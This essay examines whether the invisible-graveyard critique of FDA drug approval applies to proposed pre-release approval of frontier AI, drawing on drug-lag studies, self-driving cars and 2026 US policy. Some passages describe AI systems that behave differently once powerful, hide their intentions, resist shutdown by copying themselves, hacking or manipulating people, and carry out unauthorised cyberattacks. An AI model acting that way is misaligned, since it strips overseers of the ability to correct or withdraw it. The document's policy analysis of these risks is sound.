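# Does the invisible-graveyard argument hold when a wrong approval could be an irreversible catastrophe?

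## Approval, its two possible errors, and the 2026 dispute over an "FDA for AI"

Approval is permission that an authority gives before a product's release or use, based on evidence of safety. The best-known approval system is run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. Critics of the FDA have long complained that the system hides its worst harm, the deaths of people waiting for good drugs that arrive years late. Nobody can say who these people are, whereas the victims of a harmful drug can be named and their families protest. The critics call the unnamed dead the invisible graveyard.

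In 2026, people debated whether companies should have to get approval before releasing their most powerful AI systems, and opponents cited the invisible-graveyard argument. But some AI researchers fear that one bad release could cause human extinction, a risk no medicine poses, so it isn't obvious that an argument about medicines also applies to AI.

### Approval, liability and recall

Instead of requiring approval, a government worried about a product can let the company sell it freely and rely on liability or recall. Under liability, the company pays if a court later finds that the product did harm. Under recall, an authority can order the product off the market once problems appear. Both start to work only after release, when liability still needs a court and a company with money, and recall still needs a product that can be withdrawn.

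Approval also shifts the burden of proof to the company. A patient who sues a drug company has to show that the pill hurt her, and an agency that orders a recall usually has to show that something is wrong. A company that asks for approval has to show that its product is safe enough, and the agency refuses if the evidence is thin.

Akash Wasil and colleagues developed this idea for AI in *Affirmative Safety* (2024). They propose that a developer of high-risk AI should have to make a positive case that its activities keep risks below thresholds set by a regulator. The case would draw on the model's behaviour, what researchers can learn about its internal workings, and how the developer trained it. It would also cover company practices such as information security and emergency response. Tests that found nothing alarming would not be enough on their own to make this case.

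### Wrong approval and wrong delay

An approval authority can make two kinds of error. It makes a wrong approval, which statisticians call a Type I error, when it approves a product it should have stopped. It makes a wrong delay, or Type II error, when it refuses or holds back a product it should have approved.

A driving test is a small approval system, and examiners make both mistakes. They commit a wrong approval when they pass a learner who can't judge braking distance, and a wrong delay when they fail a safe driver because she stalled twice from nerves. She may then lose a job that requires a car.

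An invented example shows how reducing one error can increase the other. Suppose 100 of 1,000 learner drivers are unsafe. With a lenient pass mark, 20 of the unsafe learners pass and 45 of the 900 safe ones fail. With a higher mark, perhaps only 5 unsafe learners pass, but 180 safe ones fail. The higher mark keeps 15 more unsafe drivers off the road and makes 135 more safe drivers wait, which is better overall only if an unsafe driver does more than nine times the harm of a safe driver's wait. A longer test could reduce both errors by giving the examiner more information, but learners would have to queue for it.

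The old dispute over drugs is largely about how much weight to give a death from a bad drug relative to a death from a late one. Critics think the FDA sets its approval standard as if the first counted for much more. AI adds another issue to the dispute, because a wrong approval might kill everyone.

### Irreversible catastrophe

An irreversible catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over AI, after which no correction is possible. Most harms are recoverable in the sense that society can notice them, stop them and learn from them, even when they are final for their victims. When a bad drug kills people, doctors report the deaths, the agency withdraws the drug, and reviewers apply what they learned to later drugs.

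Researchers who worry about AI argue roughly as follows. The leading companies aim to build superintelligence, systems that exceed human ability. Nobody yet has a dependable way to make sure that such a system pursues what its makers intended, and a system that behaves well under test may behave differently once it has more power. A system with the wrong aims would have a reason to avoid shutdown, since it achieves nothing while it is off. If it were capable enough, it might avoid shutdown by copying itself to other computers, breaking into networks or manipulating people. Recall would then fail because nobody could withdraw the product, and there may be no court left to enforce liability.

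Oversight already seems to be getting harder. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at an institute that favours compulsory audits of AI developers, said in the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that the more powerful models become, the harder it is to understand why they act as they do. The same report describes frontier models that have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

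A dangerous system could get loose while its developer is still training or testing it, so approval required only before public release could come too late. Wasil and colleagues cover development as well as deployment, presumably for this reason.

People still disagree about how likely any of this is, and nobody can measure it the way a clinical trial measures the rate of a side effect. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, though that phrase may include outcomes short of extinction. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell told Associated Press that the companies' project is "comparable to playing Russian roulette", but gave no odds. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his part in modern AI, has for years dismissed the extinction scenario. *United States*, the lawyer Jonathan Tam's survey of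 emerging rules for frontier AI, treats both the likelihood and the timing of the gravest risks as uncertain. The estimates people cite are personal judgements, and some come from people who run AI companies.

### Hassett's remark and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a new model, Mythos, could quickly find and exploit flaws, some decades old, in widely used software. The company gave access only to a few partners. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order. He said future models that might create vulnerabilities should go through a process and be released to the public after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". According to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), the order was meant to protect business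 and government networks from cyber risks.

Taken literally, "proven safe" would have been a large change. The government already tested some models before release through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, but under agreements with the companies. According to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order*, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed such agreements in the week of Hassett's remark, and Anthropic and OpenAI had done so earlier. CAISI had by then run 40 evaluations, but it was not equipped to be an FDA for AI. It had about 30 staff and had received $30 million since 2024, according to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump that called it "chronically underfunded".

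Neil Chilson, a lawyer who writes on technology policy, replied in Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* that requiring approval for AI models would repeat the FDA's invisible graveyard across the whole economy. He opposed mandatory approval but had no objection to voluntary testing or to giving defenders early access to models that can find software flaws. By then, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had promised that Trump would keep empowering innovators, "not bureaucracy", which Chilson took as a retreat from Hassett's remark.

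Trump called off a signing ceremony on 21 May because he disliked the text, and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Associated Press, *Trump killed his own AI order*, 2026). *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that the May draft contemplated a voluntary 90-day review and that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, urged him to reconsider. Trump signed a softer version on 2 June.

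The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), repays a close reading on three points:

- The review is voluntary and lasts up to 30 days. Press summaries put those days before a model's public release. Under section 3(b) they fall before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", which can be a good deal earlier.
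- Only cyber capability counts. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of what they can do in cyberspace. A model that worried people for some other reason would fall outside.
- Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing. It stops officials from building an approval system on this order, and Congress could still pass a law that created one.

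*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that the order mostly brought more federal agencies into the testing that companies already accepted. Republican Senator Josh Hawley wanted to make participation compulsory under a bill he had written with Democrat Richard Blumenthal.

### From June to December

Ten days after the order, the government took two models off the market without an approval law by issuing an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both off for every customer. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The Commerce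 Department lifted the controls at the end of June, after Anthropic agreed to detect and address risks in the models, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

This was effectively a recall. It worked because Anthropic could cut off access and chose to obey, so it is weak evidence that a recall would work on a system that had escaped its developer's control.

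The episode did not persuade the White House to adopt an approval system. On 3 July its departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, told the Financial Times that "There will not be an FDA for AI". PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) also quotes his view that a central agency would put "sand in the gears". Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August but still had not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal and external safety auditors. In October, Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported the creation of a "Super Intelligence Force" to consult companies, infrastructure providers and the public.

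Congress has been busier, and its proposals differ a good deal in who must prove what:

| Proposal | What would happen | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act; CLAIM Act | Operators and developers of AI agents would face lawsuits over hacking | The person who sues |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The government |
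| Senate negotiators' draft | Developers would owe a "duty of care", and the government could block unsafe models | Partly the developer, who would have to show reasonable precautions on request |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Release of superintelligence would be illegal, and advanced development would stop until a federal safety agency existed | No proof would lift the ban on release |

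*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the lawsuit bills, the FRONTIER Act and the ban. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describe the Senate draft. Stan adds that the draft would override state AI laws.

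Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which puts the burden of proof on the government. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, a bill like this allows its release, whereas an approval system blocks it. That default may decide most cases for kinds of harm that have never happened.

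At the start of December 2026, no federal law in the United States required developers to obtain approval before releasing an AI model. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrat Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may move it without its Republican co-author, and that a business leaders' group now wants the government to have power to halt catastrophically risky models. But on 4 December Associated Press found no clear consensus on what a final law would contain, and Trump still prefers self-policing. Some states have already imposed duties to disclose and to submit to inspection. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

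People who ask for an "FDA for AI" have different harms in mind. Hassett was talking about software vulnerabilities. If a hospital loses its records to an AI-assisted break-in, patients may die, but engineers can patch the flaw and other hospitals can learn from it. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026) reported in October that Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned for years that AI could wipe out humanity, wants an FDA-style approval system. In September, ARI (2026), an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate to ask for binding standards and independent evaluation, arguing that advanced AI poses "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity".

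Chilson's reply to Hassett could be right about hacking without being right about extinction. Whether it holds for extinction too depends on which features of drug regulation the invisible-graveyard argument relies on, and whether catastrophic AI risk shares them.

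## The invisible-graveyard argument and the conditions it needs

Neil Chilson's main example against an "FDA for AI" was the beta-blocker, a heart medicine that reached American patients years after European ones. The example comes from research that economists and pharmacologists have built up since the early 1970s. Their argument has four steps:

1. While an agency holds back a good drug, people die whom the drug would have saved.
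2. Those deaths go uncounted, so officials have a reason to be stricter than is good for patients.
3. The strictness prevents less harm than it causes.
4. So the agency should approve drugs sooner, or on weaker evidence.

Nearly everyone grants that some people die waiting for drugs to be approved. It is harder to show that strictness causes more harm than it prevents, which depends on the effect of making reviews slightly more or less strict. Suppose an agency's reviews save 10,000 lives, but the delays cause 5,000 deaths. The agency may still be too strict if the last six months of each review account for 100 of the lives saved and 1,000 of the deaths. Whether the FDA does more good than harm overall therefore doesn't settle how strict it should be.

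### Where the idea comes from

Most readers know the phrase "invisible graveyard" from Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University who has criticised the FDA for years on the blog Marginal Revolution. He may not have been the first to use it, because Mind and Market's *Well, Baby-O, it's not exactly Mai-Thais and Yahtzee out here* (2018) credits it to a "Prof Williams", probably Walter Williams, who taught in the same department.

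The idea of the invisible graveyard is older than the phrase. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* complains that when the FDA announces a drug that will start saving lives tomorrow, nobody asks "how many people died yesterday waiting for the agency to act". *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page on a site that Tabarrok runs with the economist Daniel Klein, attributes this to news coverage. When side effects kill a child, reporters interview the grieving parents, and the officials who approved the drug get blamed. An article on the economics site Econlib quotes a former FDA commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, as saying that Congress had held hearings to criticise approvals too many times to count.

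This explains why officials might favour delay, but not how strongly. The victims of delay haven't always been invisible. Chilson himself recalls in Out of Control that more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988 to demand experimental AIDS treatments. People with a fatal diagnosis can organise, and the FDA has since created several faster routes for drugs against serious diseases. The invisible victims are those who don't yet know they will fall ill, or who would have benefited from a drug that no company developed.

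### Peltzman and the drug lag

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, made the first large attempt to measure the cost, asking whether patients had gained from the 1962 Kefauver-Harris amendments. Before the amendments, a company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. The amendments required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit and put clinical trials under the FDA's control.

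Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962. In the model, the stock of drug formulas that companies want grows with the market, and each year they close about two-thirds of the gap between that and their actual stock. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year through the 1960s, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

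Peltzman then valued the missing drugs by their consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to buyers beyond what they pay. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped once doctors had tried them, but over four years sales mostly held up. He put the lost surplus at $300–400 million a year and added about $50 million for weaker price competition. The saving from buying fewer useless drugs was $150 million at most, and he thought it was less than half that. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on prescription drugs.

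Critics soon challenged the study, including McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, a comment that reused Peltzman's title and appeared in the same journal. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, agreed with Peltzman's conclusion but not his method. He pointed out that the slowdown had begun some months before the amendments took effect, and that other countries had slowdowns too. He also doubted that sales measure health benefits, since worthless patent medicines had once made fortunes.

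Peltzman's own figures also give some ground for doubt. He checked new drugs against the American Medical Association's evaluations and counted as questionable any that seemed ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative. Of the 80 drugs introduced in 1960–62, 16 were questionable, compared with 9 of 94 in 1964–70. He argued that waste had fallen only in proportion to the total value of new drugs. But he also wrote that his analysis was "inadequate when applied to unusually harmful or beneficial drugs", and he left those to a companion study. A method that works on ordinary drugs is of little use for judging the rare disaster that approval is partly meant to prevent.

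Comparing countries avoids some of these problems. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, called the later arrival of medicines in America the drug lag. By his counts, which Peltzman used, the United States got 1.13 new drugs for every one in Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 in 1966–71. A worldwide slowdown can't explain that change, because it would have hit Britain too. Congress's auditors later found that four of the five foreign countries they studied approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster than the United States.

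Delay may also discourage companies from developing drugs. Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues (2019), in *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D*, studied drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2005. In disease categories where review took three months longer, companies had on average one fewer drug in development. But the categories also differ in other ways that could explain this. For example, a disease that is hard to treat may both slow reviewers and discourage companies.

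### Counting lives

Gieringer estimated the effect of delay in deaths instead of dollars. He took the fall in American death rates between 1950 and 1977 for diseases such as high blood pressure, stroke and pneumonia, and asked medical experts how much of it new drugs had caused. Their answers came to 50 to 102 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people. He left tuberculosis out of his lower bound because the main drugs against it were older. If each year's delay postponed all such benefits by a year, it would cause 32,000 to 76,000 deaths a decade. He then scaled this to the FDA's actual review times, which various reports put between 8 and 19 months for important drugs, and got a range of 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade.

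He also estimated how many people strict approval had protected. He listed the drug disasters since 1950, most of which happened abroad, and calculated how many more casualties America would have had at the rate of other developed countries. He got about 5,000 deaths and disabling injuries a decade, or 10,000 at worst. By these estimates, delay harmed at least twice as many people as strict approval protected, and possibly more than twenty times as many.

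Gieringer listed several weaknesses in his own analysis. The experts' figures were "best guess" estimates. Most of the gains came from drugs that the FDA had approved before 1962, when delays were short. A delay also doesn't always postpone a drug's whole benefit. Blood-pressure drugs, for example, were underused for over a decade after approval, until a public campaign persuaded people to take them. On the other hand, he left out the drugs that regulation had kept from existing at all, and the lasting damage from nonfatal strokes and other illnesses.

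Gieringer's comparison also counts harms from the FDA's whole review time, but benefits only from its being stricter than foreign regulators, who reviewed drugs too. This mismatch matters less than it might because the auditors' gap of 6 to 18 months is close to the delays he used.

The uncertainty is easier to see with beta-blockers, because everyone agrees that they save lives. In November 1981 the FDA approved one of them, timolol, for preventing second heart attacks, seven months after a trial showed that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. Gieringer estimated that those seven months led to 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. But Wardell had argued that there was good evidence for the whole class by 1974, and counting from then, Gieringer got 45,000 to 70,000. Louis Lasagna, a leading drug researcher who had worked with Wardell, estimated 119,000 deaths from a seven-year delay, according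 to the Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Congress*. Wardell estimated in 1979 that a single beta-blocker on sale in Sweden, alprenolol, could have saved more than 10,000 American lives a year, according to the Foundation for Economic Education.

So the same delay caused 4,000 deaths or 119,000, depending largely on when one thinks the evidence became good enough. An approval agency exists to make that judgement, and it has to do so without knowing, as later critics do, that the drugs worked. The FDA had asked for long-term animal studies because of a suspected risk, and it was not foolish to worry. Practolol, another beta-blocker, led to about 1,000 injury claims in Britain, where doctors recognised the harm only after 250,000 patient-years of use. American doctors could also have prescribed propranolol, which had been on sale since 1968, although most were reluctant to use a drug for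 a purpose that the FDA had not approved.

Even the lowest of these estimates is a great many deaths for seven months, so the case that the FDA was too slow with beta-blockers is strong, though the size of the loss is still uncertain.

### Faster review and the drugs approved at the deadline

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that the faster reviews gained patients 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. Their "extreme upper bound" on the losses was 56,000 life-years, based on drugs that were submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons. Even at that bound, the estimated gains were more than three times the losses.

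Philipson and colleagues estimated an economic gain from sales and converted it into life-years, rather than counting observed deaths. According to NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, they warned that their only data were approval dates, withdrawal dates and drug sales. Their bound on losses covers only withdrawn drugs, so it omits any harm from drugs that stay on sale with severe new warnings.

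In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues also looked at those warnings. They found that drugs approved in the two months before a review deadline were four to five times as likely as others to be withdrawn or to need a serious safety warning later. Relias Media's *News Briefs* adds that these drugs did worse than both drugs approved sooner and drugs that missed the deadline. If the deadline drugs were simply the difficult cases, the drugs that missed the deadline should have done at least as badly.

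The FDA found mistakes in the study. Carpenter acknowledged them in a letter that July, though he said the agency's own records also contained errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after correction, the 88 drugs approved near deadlines between 1993 and 2005 had a 15 per cent chance of a severe safety problem. Carpenter kept his conclusion. His finding doesn't contradict that of Philipson and colleagues, because more reviewers can speed up every decision while a deadline makes some of the decisions just before it worse. It suggests that the way an agency speeds up matters as much as the speed it reaches.

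### The worst errors: thalidomide and Vioxx

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. About 10,000 babies worldwide were born with severely malformed limbs and other defects. The drug had been on sale for about four years before a German paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, linked it to the defects in November 1961. The manufacturer withdrew it within two weeks, and other countries followed.

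Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the American company, Merrell, for better data. Gieringer estimated that approval would have caused another 10,000 to 19,000 casualties there. He thought the escape was mostly luck. Later animal studies missed the harm in 13 of 22 experiments, so more laboratory tests might well have cleared the drug. The Cato Institute (2024) likewise disputes that Kelsey was a heroine, arguing that she was simply waiting for information. She had found that the file consisted mostly of anecdotes and testimonials from doctors the company employed.

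Kelsey didn't have to foresee the birth defects, though, because the burden of proof was on Merrell. Its evidence was thin, and the drug stayed off the US market while she waited. Meanwhile, babies born in Europe revealed the harm. The toll would have been higher if no country had waited, but the evidence came from countries that hadn't.

In Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, David Henderson quotes an article in which he and Charles Hooper argue that the 1962 law "would have done little or nothing" to prevent the tragedy and has caused deaths ever since. They are right that proof of efficacy would not have revealed the birth defects. But the law also tightened control over experimental use, which mattered because Merrell had already given thalidomide to some American doctors for trials.

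The harm from rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was less visible. The FDA approved this painkiller in May 1999, and it was one of Carpenter's deadline drugs. In a trial the following year, patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. In 2004 a placebo-controlled trial showed that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke, and Merck withdrew it that September, more than five years after approval. David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

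That estimate is many times larger than any disaster on Gieringer's list, so his figure of 5,000 to 10,000 casualties a decade would be a poor guide to the years around 2000. Vioxx also weakens the claim that only delay has invisible victims. Heart attacks are common, and in most cases nobody could tell whether the drug had caused a patient's heart attack. The victims of Vioxx were as anonymous as those of the beta-blocker delay, and researchers detected both harms by comparing groups of patients.

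Still, because Vioxx was a drug, it could harm only people who took it, and Merck prevented harm from new doses by taking it off the shelves.

### How strict should the threshold be?

When a company compares patients who take a drug with patients who don't, a useless drug will sometimes look effective by luck. Under the FDA's usual threshold, this happens 2.5 per cent of the time, whatever the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, trace this convention to quality control in manufacturing, where rejecting a good product has quite different consequences.

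They proposed choosing the threshold by Bayesian decision analysis, which involves assigning a loss to each kind of error, estimating how likely the drug is to work, and picking the trial size and threshold that minimize the expected loss. The loss from a wrong approval is the side effects of an ineffective drug. The loss from a wrong rejection is the suffering and death that a working drug would have prevented, which they estimated from national data on the burden of disease. They also counted the people harmed during the trial. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) is a later version of the analysis.

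The best threshold for pancreatic cancer, which kills 99 per cent of patients with the most advanced stage within five years, was 27.9 per cent, about eleven times the conventional level. Most of these patients will die anyway, so approving an ineffective drug does them little harm, while rejecting an effective one may take away their chance of survival. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, the best threshold was 1.2 per cent, about half the conventional level. By this measure the FDA was too strict with pancreatic cancer drugs and too lenient with prostate cancer drugs. Montazerhodjat and Lo call it "uninformed and vacuous" to criticise the agency without specifying the burden of the disease.

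A simplified version, with the size of the trial fixed, shows how the pass mark moves. Suppose a trial produces a score that averages 0 for a useless drug and d for a working one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A larger trial has a larger d and so separates the two better. Let K be the expected loss from approving the drug if it is useless, divided by the expected loss from rejecting it if it works, each weighted by how likely that case was before the trial. At the best pass mark the two expected losses are equal, so the score there must be exactly K times as likely from a working drug as from a useless one. For bell-shaped scores this gives

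pass mark = d/2 + (ln K)/d

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table works this out for a conventional trial, which has a d of 2.8.

| K (relative loss from a wrong approval) | Useless drugs that pass | Working drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 98% |
| 1 | 8% | 92% |
| 4.8 | 2.5% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.006% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | almost none | 0.02% |

The conventional threshold therefore fits someone who thinks that useless and working drugs are equally common and that a wrong approval is nearly five times as bad as a wrong rejection. With K at 1,000, an agency that ran the same trial would approve only 14 per cent of working drugs. Testing four times as many patients would double d and raise that share to 94 per cent. A very large loss calls for more evidence, and so more delay, but not a permanent ban.

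All of this requires K to be a finite number that somebody can estimate. As K grows without limit, so does the pass mark, until no trial of any size would be enough. If K is finite but nobody knows whether it is nearer 1 or 1,000,000, the recommendations in the table range from approving nearly all working drugs to approving almost none. Montazerhodjat and Lo can avoid this problem because in their model a wrong approval harms a known number of patients through a known kind of side effect. Their method could include thalidomide as a small chance of a large loss. It has no obvious way to include the loss of everyone, including all future patients, unless someone first puts a value on that loss.

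### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a useful test outside medicine because they present the invisible-graveyard argument in its simplest form. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, so any delay to a safer car means more deaths. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, compared releasing self-driving cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the modelled scenarios, and in many it saved hundreds of thousands more over 30 years. This was partly because cars would improve with experience on the road.

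Their early-release scenario started in 2020, but driverless cars were not in widespread use that soon. The cars that arrived were much better than the 10 per cent standard. In 2025 researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared its record over 56.7 million miles with that of human drivers in the same places. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. These differences are too large to be luck, though the company produced the comparison itself. The mileage is too low to show much about deaths, because American drivers kill only about one person in every 80 million miles.

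The errors were also visible and easy to correct. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a rival company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit within weeks, and Cruise recalled the software from its whole fleet. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and federal investigators opened an inquiry within days.

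The argument for early release looks right for self-driving cars, at least those that are already safer than human drivers. Each crash harms a few people, crashes are hard to hide, a company can stop its fleet overnight, and there are billions of miles of human driving to compare with. But Kalra and Groves's calculations leave out the delay that releasing a product too early can cause. In Cruise's case, one bad crash, badly handled, ended up closing the company's whole service.

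### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after it

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which produces open-ended text or other output (FDA, 2026). These devices can answer questions that no tester thought of, and their behaviour can change when a supplier updates the underlying model. According to Mondaq (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before release, a change in the direction its critics want, in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might have to retest a device regularly against fixed thresholds and have clinicians review samples of its real use.

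The agency proposes to judge devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would count as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with the same supervision by doctors. This resembles the reasoning of Montazerhodjat and Lo, in which the strictness of the evidence required depends on what is at stake.

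Under the proposal, which is only a discussion paper, the agency can approve with less evidence if it will learn of any problems soon enough afterwards and can still act on them. Monitoring reduces the harm from a wrong approval but doesn't make one less likely.

### What the argument needs

The examples of drugs, cars and medical software all suggest the same four conditions. When these hold, it makes sense to compare deaths from delay with deaths from bad approvals, and to loosen the approval standard if delay causes more.

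- **The harm has a limit.** A bad drug harms the people who take it, and in the case of thalidomide their children. The largest plausible toll may be terrible, but it is a number, so one can compare it with the toll of waiting.
- **Somebody notices in time.** Detection doesn't have to be quick. Japanese doctors prescribed clioquinol, a diarrhoea drug that crippled or blinded thousands, for some 14 years before the country banned it. But the harm has to show while there is still something to save, and before so many people depend on the product that nobody can give it up.
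- **Somebody can withdraw the product.** Merck could stop selling Vioxx, and Cruise could park its cars. Neither the pill nor the car could resist.
- **There is something to compare with.** Researchers found the harm from Vioxx by means of a placebo group, and Americans learned about thalidomide from Europe. Without a control group or another country, even the size of the invisible graveyard would be guesswork. Tabarrok's proposal on Marginal Revolution that countries recognise one another's approvals depends on the same thing, since somebody has to go first.

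The effect on the argument depends on which condition fails. If detection or recall is slow, a wrong approval does more harm, and an agency can allow for that by raising K and demanding more evidence. Without a comparison the estimates become vague, but more testing may improve them. If the harm has no limit, K has no agreed value and the calculation can't be done. An AI system that escaped its developers' control could break all four conditions, since it might hide its intentions, resist withdrawal and leave no unaffected country for comparison.

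Chilson argues that delaying an AI model could do even more harm than delaying a medicine, because it might slow progress across the whole economy. He may be right, but greater harm from delay wouldn't restore any of the four conditions the invisible-graveyard argument needs. We would still have no estimate of the harm from a wrong approval to compare it with.

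## Which errors can be undone

Drug regulators have approved harmful drugs and held back good ones, and they have recovered from both kinds of mistake. Whether a regulator of advanced AI could also recover depends on what makes a mistake irreversible, a word people use loosely.

### What "irreversible" means

A loss is irreversible if nothing can restore what was lost. Taken literally, that covers nearly everything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that if Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he never gets the afternoon back. Losing a wisdom tooth is also irreversible, but nobody thinks it needs a special rule. Sunstein suggests that irreversibility in this everyday sense is an amplifier that makes a serious harm worse. Irreversibility is also a matter of degree. People can replant a forest, for instance,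 so the useful question is how much that would cost and how long it would take. The philosopher Neil Manson (2007) separated thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, which helps to explain why people who argue about it often misunderstand each other.

Whether a loss can be undone is a separate question from how large or how likely it is. The 2008 financial crisis was enormous, but most economies had recovered within several years. An asteroid strike that wiped out humanity would be permanent, but the chance of one this century is tiny. Extinction by AI would also be permanent whether or not it is likely, so its probability needs a separate argument.

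### Deaths from delay are final too

Wrong delays can do permanent harm, just as wrong approvals can, so the case for requiring approval for AI can't simply rest on treating delays as temporary. "Any death, of any living creature, is irreversible," as Sunstein writes, and that includes the 4,000 or more heart patients who, by Gieringer's estimate, died in the seven months before the FDA approved timolol. Sunstein found the same problem in climate policy. Cutting fossil fuels may push countries towards nuclear power, which also carries irreversible risks, and nobody can recover the money spent on the switch. He concludes that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility".

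This objection may not defeat a narrower distinction between losses that are final for their victims and losses that also end society's ability to correct its mistakes. The reforms that followed thalidomide and the AIDS protests came too late for many patients, but they limited the number of later victims. Extinction or a permanent loss of control would leave nobody able to make such reforms. Someone can accept this distinction without thinking that a death caused by AI is worse than a death caused by a late medicine.

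The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar line in 2002, when he defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He called lesser global disasters "endurable". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of a book critical of this field, objects that he set the bar unnecessarily high and so pushed some of the worst violence in history into a lower category. "Endurable" is an odd word for a world war, which many people did not survive. But one can use Bostrom's line to ask whether anyone would be left to recover, and not to rank suffering.

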